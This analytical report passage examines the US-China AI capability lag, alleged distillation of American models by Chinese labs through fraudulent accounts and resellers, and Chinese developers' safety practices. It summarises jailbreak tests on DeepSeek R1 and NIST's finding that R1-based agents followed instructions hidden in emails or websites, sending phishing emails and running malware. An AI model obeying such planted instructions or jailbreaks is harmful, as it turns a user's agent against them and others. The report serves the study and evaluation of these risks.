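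The second estimate is imprecise because uncertainty about K3's score alone allows a lag of about three to seven months. The 90% range for the score is 153.9 to 158.2. According to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, the American frontier passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026.

K3 was clearly behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American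 models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven in ten for the two most reliable models.

The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Raschka chose it because it keeps models on a common scale, while the tests in the company's Intelligence Index change over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, was 64.

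By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because a model's lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model replaces it. The lag is therefore lowest on release day. On 3 December K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

| Date | Measured by | Chinese model | Lag in months |
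|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | several | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| January 2025 | Raschka | R1 | 4.3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro | 8 |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Intelligence Index | K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Raschka | K3 | 3.1 |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | K3.1 Pro | 2.1 |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | K3.1 Pro | 3.1 |

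Raschka's figures are the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, since he used the same method for R1 and the newest models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute also found a smaller lag, with open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But CAISI's trend shows no clear narrowing up to V4, and K3.1 Pro appeared too recently for anyone to know whether Moonshot can stay so close.

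### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark, so the six-month difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. Developers choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

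Moonshot's results for K3 have a similar weakness. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

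Public tests also tend to overstate models' abilities, because developers can train on the questions or on very similar ones, sometimes by accident. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was also wide on CAISI's private and semi-private tests. On ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%. CAISI built some of its tests and is part of a government with a stake in the result, so independent researchers should ideally repeat them, but that is difficult without making the tests public.

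Even good public benchmarks lose their value as models approach the maximum score. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses a different set of benchmarks for each period and sets the best result in each to 100. At the start of one period, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. By the end, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. Someone who looked only at those benchmarks in December 2024 would have concluded that DeepSeek had caught up, although OpenAI had already released o1, which was stronger on harder reasoning problems.

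An index that runs from 0 to 100 has the same problem. A leader's gain from 90 to 95 looks small, but it more than doubles the odds of success. Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, and this compression near the top of the scale could have been the reason. scaling01 tested this by converting the scores to a scale without limits, and found that Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, were still improving faster. Other possible reasons include distillation and the relative ease of following a leader. scaling01 had also looked at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which makes Chinese progress look faster than it was on average.

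American companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until 7 April, when it gave access only to selected users. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum user estimated that public Chinese models were less than two months behind American ones, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher in April than Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. The user thought the true gap was about six months when Mythos was included.

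But an unreleased model changes the backward-looking lag only if it was the first to reach the Chinese model's level. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161, well above K3's 155.5, but public American models had reached K3's level before Anthropic announced Mythos, so including it would leave K3's backward-looking lag unchanged. It would lengthen the forward-looking lag, because Chinese companies would have further to go. An earlier private model at K3's level would lengthen the backward-looking lag, and Raschka warns that American companies may have reached the scores he used before releasing the models.

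### Forecasts that China will draw level

In *Prediction* (Dborin), the founder of an AI start-up extrapolated from the shrinking gap between open and closed models to predict that someone would release an open model at the frontier on 3 December 2026. The forecast was more precise than most on this subject, and it was wrong. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. It was also 11 to 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

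The same method gives contradictory results with different data. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch AI's index. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-term gap mainly to economics, since companies need revenue to pay for better models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

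A more limited forecast also seems to have been wrong, this time because it underestimated China. scaling01 used Epoch AI's index to predict that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, a lag of 11 months. Based on Moonshot's faster trend, the date was late December 2026. Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch's index, only slightly below the estimate for Mythos. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic released Fable 5. The two indexes are not interchangeable, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that 11 months was too long.

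tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Neither lag answers that, because some Chinese progress depends on American models and chips and might slow down too.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months does not say how much better the leader's models are. That also depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

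$$\text{gap in ability} \approx \text{lag} \times \text{speed of the frontier}$$

Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore equals a gap of about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8.2 at the faster one. If China stayed seven months behind throughout, the gap in scores between Chinese and American models would still have more than doubled.

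Epoch AI's figures for open models are another reason to measure the gap in ability as well as time, because the time alone probably makes it seem smaller. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, but 8 points lower. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. It is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

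The length of the tasks that models can do makes the effect easier to see. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every $T$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind, the leader can do tasks longer by a factor of $2^{L/T}$. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that closed models double their time horizon every 5.5 months:

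$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

If task length at the frontier doubled every four months instead, as scaling01 estimates for software tasks, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. If it doubled every three months, they would be 2.8 times as long.

Even a constant factor produces a growing difference in hours. With a factor of 1.74, the follower can do tasks of about 34 minutes when the leader can do one-hour tasks, and tasks of about seven hours when the leader can do 12-hour tasks. But Mozilla estimates that open models double their time horizon every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though this is another extrapolation and could prove wrong, as Dborin's did.

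Whether to measure the American lead in time or in ability depends on the argument. A hawk who wants American companies to have time to stop and repair a dangerous system will care about the number of months, and three months is little time however impressive the American models are. Someone worried about cyberattacks or military power will care more about the difference in ability, which can be large even when the lag is short.

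### Whether the "crossover point" was brief

Amodei expected the number of companies with good reasoning models to fall rapidly, but it rose. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were making models at the Chinese frontier. Over 17 days in April 2026, four of them released models at about the level of GPT-5, the best American model of August 2025. The comparison with GPT-5 is CAISI's for V4 Pro and is based on Epoch AI's index for the other three. On that index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and o1 scored 142.7.

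| Company | Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | similar to GPT-5 |

Many more Chinese companies have models of their own. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun and several others. Xiaomi, which mainly makes phones and household devices, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for almost a fifth of use on OpenRouter. But wide use doesn't prove that a model is capable, and some of these models are well below the frontier, so four is a safer count of strong developers than a dozen.

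A defender of Amodei could reply that "good" should mean good for its time. Fewer models meet that standard, because Gul describes the frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no Chinese company has ever led it. But R1 did not lead it either, and if a model only has to be about as close to the frontier as R1 was, K3 and K3.1 Pro qualify, more than a year after the crossover point should have passed.

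Amodei's reasoning may have failed because later companies did not have to spend as much as the leaders had. Better algorithms kept lowering the cost of a given level of ability, as he himself had argued, and DeepSeek and others published their methods. Distillation may also have helped. The larger number of Chinese developers makes China harder to hold back, since others can continue if one runs short of chips or makes a bad decision. It also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because the Chinese government would have to ensure that many developers complied.

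## The claim that Chinese models were copied from American ones

If DeepSeek trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, R1's closeness to o1 is poor evidence of what Chinese companies can do alone. The White House accused DeepSeek of this when R1 came out, and Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies of copying its models. The published record makes it unlikely that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning ability. The evidence is much stronger that Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale by 2026, though nobody has a good estimate of how much it helped them.

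### What OpenAI and DeepSeek said about R1

David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security also reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets other companies' software send questions to its models. The extraction is consistent with distillation, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek did with the data or which model it trained.

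OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release. In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Both statements are about the training of R1's successors, so they don't show how DeepSeek made R1.

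Mahmood was less careful in his written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, stating as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He pointed out that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model, but external data need not come from another company's model.

DeepSeek's researchers answered in the *Nature* version of that paper, in September 2025, denying that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They said V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. But they conceded that some web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. The same is probably true of most models trained on recent web text.

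### Distillation through a paid interface

A company can distil a model without ever having its weights. In outline, it does the following:

1. It buys access to the stronger model (the "teacher"), if necessary through a reseller that hides who the customer is.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of prompts, each designed to draw out a skill it wants to copy.
3. It throws away bad answers, for instance by running the code they contain.
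4. It trains its own model (the "student") to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

If the teacher answered a question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the last step adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This number is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Someone with the teacher's weights could also train the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which provides much more information per example. Paid interfaces mostly reveal only the text, which is why scaling01 thinks "real" distillation requires access to the model itself.

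Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers used the text-only method in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reported the case after reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne published the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

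The teacher can also write practice problems for reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts. Grading is useful for tasks such as writing, which DeepSeek found hard to score when it trained R1.

DeepSeek's own experiments give some idea of how much distillation can transfer. Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples that they had made with R1's help, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When they gave the same base model large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it scored only 47.0%. So a small model can gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning alone. But the distilled model still scored below R1's 79.8%, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% after training on the same examples. Distillation still requires a capable base model, which a company has to produce through its own pretraining.

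The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stop producing original ideas and have to wait for the teacher model's developer to make the next breakthrough.

### Why R1-Zero counts against the accusation

The strongest form of the accusation is that R1 got its reasoning ability from o1. R1-Zero makes that hard to believe, because it nearly matched R1 on AIME without worked solutions to imitate or another model to grade its answers. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have bought long reasoning examples directly from o1.

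This argument depends on DeepSeek having described its training honestly, but other laboratories could test the method. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told the journal's reporters that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not learned from OpenAI's outputs. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without those outputs.

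V3's base model might still have learned some reasoning from web text generated by OpenAI's models, and reinforcement learning might then have strengthened it. DeepSeek's paper addresses this with an older experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have contained o1's answers. After reinforcement learning, it did better than GPT-4o on AIME problems. o1's answers are therefore not needed to explain such a result, though older OpenAI models may have helped.

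OpenAI's outputs could also have entered the training that developed R1 from R1-Zero's method, in which DeepSeek did use written examples. But that training added little to R1-Zero's mathematical ability and mainly made the answers more pleasant to read, so any OpenAI outputs used at this stage probably improved R1's style much more than its reasoning.

### The campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026

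The later allegations are more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against people affiliated with Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the think tank SCSP, compiles the figures.

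| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic dates the Alibaba campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. Many ordinary customers send that many, so someone would have to compare thousands of accounts to see the pattern.

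Anthropic said it used data attached to the requests to trace some to specific DeepSeek researchers and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would be a way to get examples of reasoning from a model that doesn't reveal its own.

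SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with all four companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, and Google reported more attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. All three are unlikely to have mistaken ordinary use for distillation.

DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the original accusation, accounts for 150,000 of the exchanges in the table, less than 1% of the total. If those exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would add up to 750 million tokens, about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. But if each exchange produced one usable example, they would provide almost a fifth as many examples as DeepSeek used in the main round of example-based training for R1.

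### Moonshot's K3 and the Chinese replies

In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. But OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

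China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said the accusation lacked any evidence and pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American and Chinese models. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the threat of sanctions a double standard.

The point about timing is partly right. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot must have done most of K3's pretraining before Fable 5 came out. But MiniMax had needed just three weeks for reinforcement learning on an earlier model, so Moonshot had time to use Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training. It could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

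Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with them at meetings in Chengdu that month. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### Countermeasures and the delay to GLM-5.5

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based, its head of national security told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). By early 2026 it had built software to recognise distillation requests, tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that distillers abused most, and begun sharing warning signs with other AI companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other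 models without making them worse for customers.

The US government had fewer tools because its export controls did not cover distillation, Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. On 22 April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The White House issued a memo on the subject the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memo accused foreign entities based mainly in China of such attacks but named no companies. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a follow-up by the think tank IAPS, argued that the memo also needed to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

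By November the companies' defences may have begun to work. Z.ai missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.ai depended on American models enough that losing access to them helped delay a release.

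This account is anonymous and covers only one model. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing base model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. If so, Z.ai could still make progress of its own even as access to American models got harder.

### How much distillation contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. None of them estimated how much distillation contributed, and all of them have an interest in the answer.

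scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation from the point in autumn 2025 when Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index began to rise faster than American ones. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate, and Chinese companies may simply have trained their models for the kinds of task in the index. The most scaling01 will conclude is that distillation accounts for more than none of the gains.

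The longer history doesn't fit the official's view very well. SCSP's approximate figures from Epoch AI's index show the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out, then growing to 9 by November 2025. American companies say distillation intensified during 2025, so if it were the main cause of Chinese progress, the lead would probably have kept shrinking. This is weak evidence too, because American companies might have pulled ahead for other reasons, and distillation might have kept the lead from growing more. SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish China's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

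### What depends on the answer

If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, a lag of a few months doesn't mean they could lead. The lag would depend partly on how easily they can get answers from the newest American model, not on chip controls alone, and it might grow if American companies cut off that access. If the companies depend on American models only slightly, the efficiency of Chinese models is China's own achievement, and better safeguards against distillation would barely slow China down. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

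Anthropic cites distillation in defending the export controls. It argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models, and that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips. The first argument is reasonable for the models of 2026 but much weaker for R1, given what R1-Zero could do. The second is weaker than it sounds. If Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 144 billion tokens, about 1% of V3's pretraining data. Training a student model on that much text takes little compute, so the chips matter more for building the base model and for any reinforcement learning that follows.

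The evidence suggests that R1's reasoning ability was mostly homegrown, though its base model had been trained on some of OpenAI's output. For the Chinese models of 2026, the answer is probably somewhere between the two extremes. The new safeguards might have provided a cleaner test, since Chinese companies that depend heavily on American models should fall further behind once they lose access to them. But the US restricted the companies' remote access to chips in the same month that the GLM-5.5 delay became public. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A longer lag in 2027 could therefore come from the safeguards or the chip restrictions.

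## The claim that Chinese developers would neglect safety

R1 had much weaker safeguards than its American rivals. Hawks took this as a sign that safety would suffer if China led in AI. Advocates of cooperation expected Chinese developers to take up safety work as their models grew stronger. Tests in 2025 confirmed that R1's safeguards were weak. In the second half of 2026, Chinese companies began to delay or alter some releases because of the risks, but their models still refused fewer dangerous requests than the leading American ones.

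### What each camp expected

Amodei explained the hawks' concern in an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025. He said one law can bind every American company, so each can be somewhat cautious without falling behind the others, but no law binds both American and Chinese companies. If the two countries were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. With a two-year lead, the US could spend six months making its own systems safe. Weak safeguards at China's leading AI company made such a lead look more valuable.

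Amodei urged DeepSeek to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He didn't claim that Chinese developers would always neglect safety.

Advocates of cooperation were more hopeful. They argued that a developer has little reason to guard against harm its models can't yet do, and that China's government has its own reasons to fear cyberattacks and systems it cannot control. They therefore expected Chinese companies to take more precautions as their models became more dangerous.

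The two expectations differ on what Chinese companies would do once their models could cause serious harm, though neither gave a date. R1 was not such a model. Amodei said he did not think the models of early 2025 were "literally dangerous", though models might become so later that year or the next. Chinese companies' actions in 2026 are therefore a better test than R1's safeguards.

### Tests of R1 in 2025

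Anthropic tests whether models will provide information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against providing this information. He gave no scores, and he runs a competitor, but other tests soon had similar results.

Many safety tests of R1 used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection, and R1 blocked none of them. The sample is small, so a model that blocks one in twenty such prompts on average would still block none of the 50 about 8% of the time.

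Two later tests compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, against OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 120 harmful prompts in six categories and 96 jailbreak prompts. NIST, a US government agency, tested R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Its results were published on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

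| Test | R1-0528 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| FlagEval, direct harmful prompts | 30.0% | 5.8% (o3), 4.2% (o4-mini) |
| FlagEval, jailbreak prompts | 39.6% | 0% (both) |
| NIST, malicious requests with a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |

The two jailbreak figures for R1-0528 differ widely because the result depends heavily on which prompts and jailbreaks a test uses. Comparing models within one test is more informative than any single percentage.

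NIST also tested how easily agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, can be hijacked. An attacker can do this by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a website. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

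NIST's third finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is a reason to distrust their answers on political subjects, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek neglected safety, because Chinese law requires developers to control political content. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that the models were more likely to produce harmful content in English than in Chinese, so DeepSeek may have put more work into its Chinese safeguards.

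Training R1 to reason may have made it less safe. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta. R1's harmful answers did not surprise the researchers, since DeepSeek had not given it extensive safety training.

### How much open weights explain

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. Some early comparisons therefore tested a Chinese model without filters against an American model with them. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, but OpenAI's filter had apparently rejected 44.8% of the prompts before they reached o3-mini.

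NIST's evaluation has a similar limitation. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to businesses that run the models themselves, but not necessarily to people who use DeepSeek's app.

DeepSeek made the same point in a safety section that it added to the *Nature* version of its paper, where it was at least willing to publish a very poor result for its own model. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the company's own test questions, and to 85.9% with jailbreaks added. Every model the researchers tested did worse with jailbreaks. Open models did worst, which the researchers blamed on the lack of a "risk control system" around copies that people run themselves.

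But TechRepublic reports that the American models in NIST's comparison complied with only 5% to 12% of harmful requests, and one of those models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist jailbreaks much better than R1 did.

Publishing the weights is also the developer's own decision, and it can't be reversed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that after a release, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. A determined user can edit the weights so that the model stops refusing, and this works on American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. Training an open model to refuse therefore mainly stops careless or casual misuse. To stop determined attackers, a developer has to remove the dangerous ability before release or keep the weights private.

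### Promises and frameworks

Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. DeepSeek did not take part in the second round, held in July 2025. Some Chinese companies had also signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which developers from several countries promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments by October 2025, though it called compliance elsewhere "patchy" as well.

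Official guidance increasingly addressed severe risks. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, covered open models and catastrophic risks more extensively than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A third version followed in September 2026. But *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

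In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open-source AI and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

In 2026, two Chinese companies delayed products or made them less capable for the sake of safety. This is stronger evidence that they take safety seriously than signing a commitment, which requires almost nothing of a company.

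### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data removal

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. The model was unusually good at hacking. Z.ai measured its score on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws also given to Kimi K3, at 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them. The delay gave defenders some time, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

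Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its hacking ability had risen steadily during training, and Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect:

1. It chose recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, and left the software's usual defences switched on.
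2. It gave the model the source code, the compiled program and a short hint.
3. The model had three attempts to take control of the program and run any code it liked.

A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models for context.

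| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, or 9.5 points out of 57.2. A model that succeeds on 81% of such tasks is still very useful to an attacker. But the removal moved K3.1 Pro from first among these open models at hacking to below V4.1 Flash. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. All the scores come from the company's own test.

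Moonshot may also have been thinking about regulators. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Washington was also already putting pressure on the company. The removal was a real precaution whatever the motive, but a company that acts mainly under pressure might stop when the pressure eases.

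### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published its risk policy on 3 December 2026, almost two years after R1. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve a model's weights separately from its online service, and will test models without the service's filters before deciding whether to publish the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk.

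| Tier | Ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | the model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | further risk analysis, strict precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at the frontier or beyond | committee approval and evidence that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

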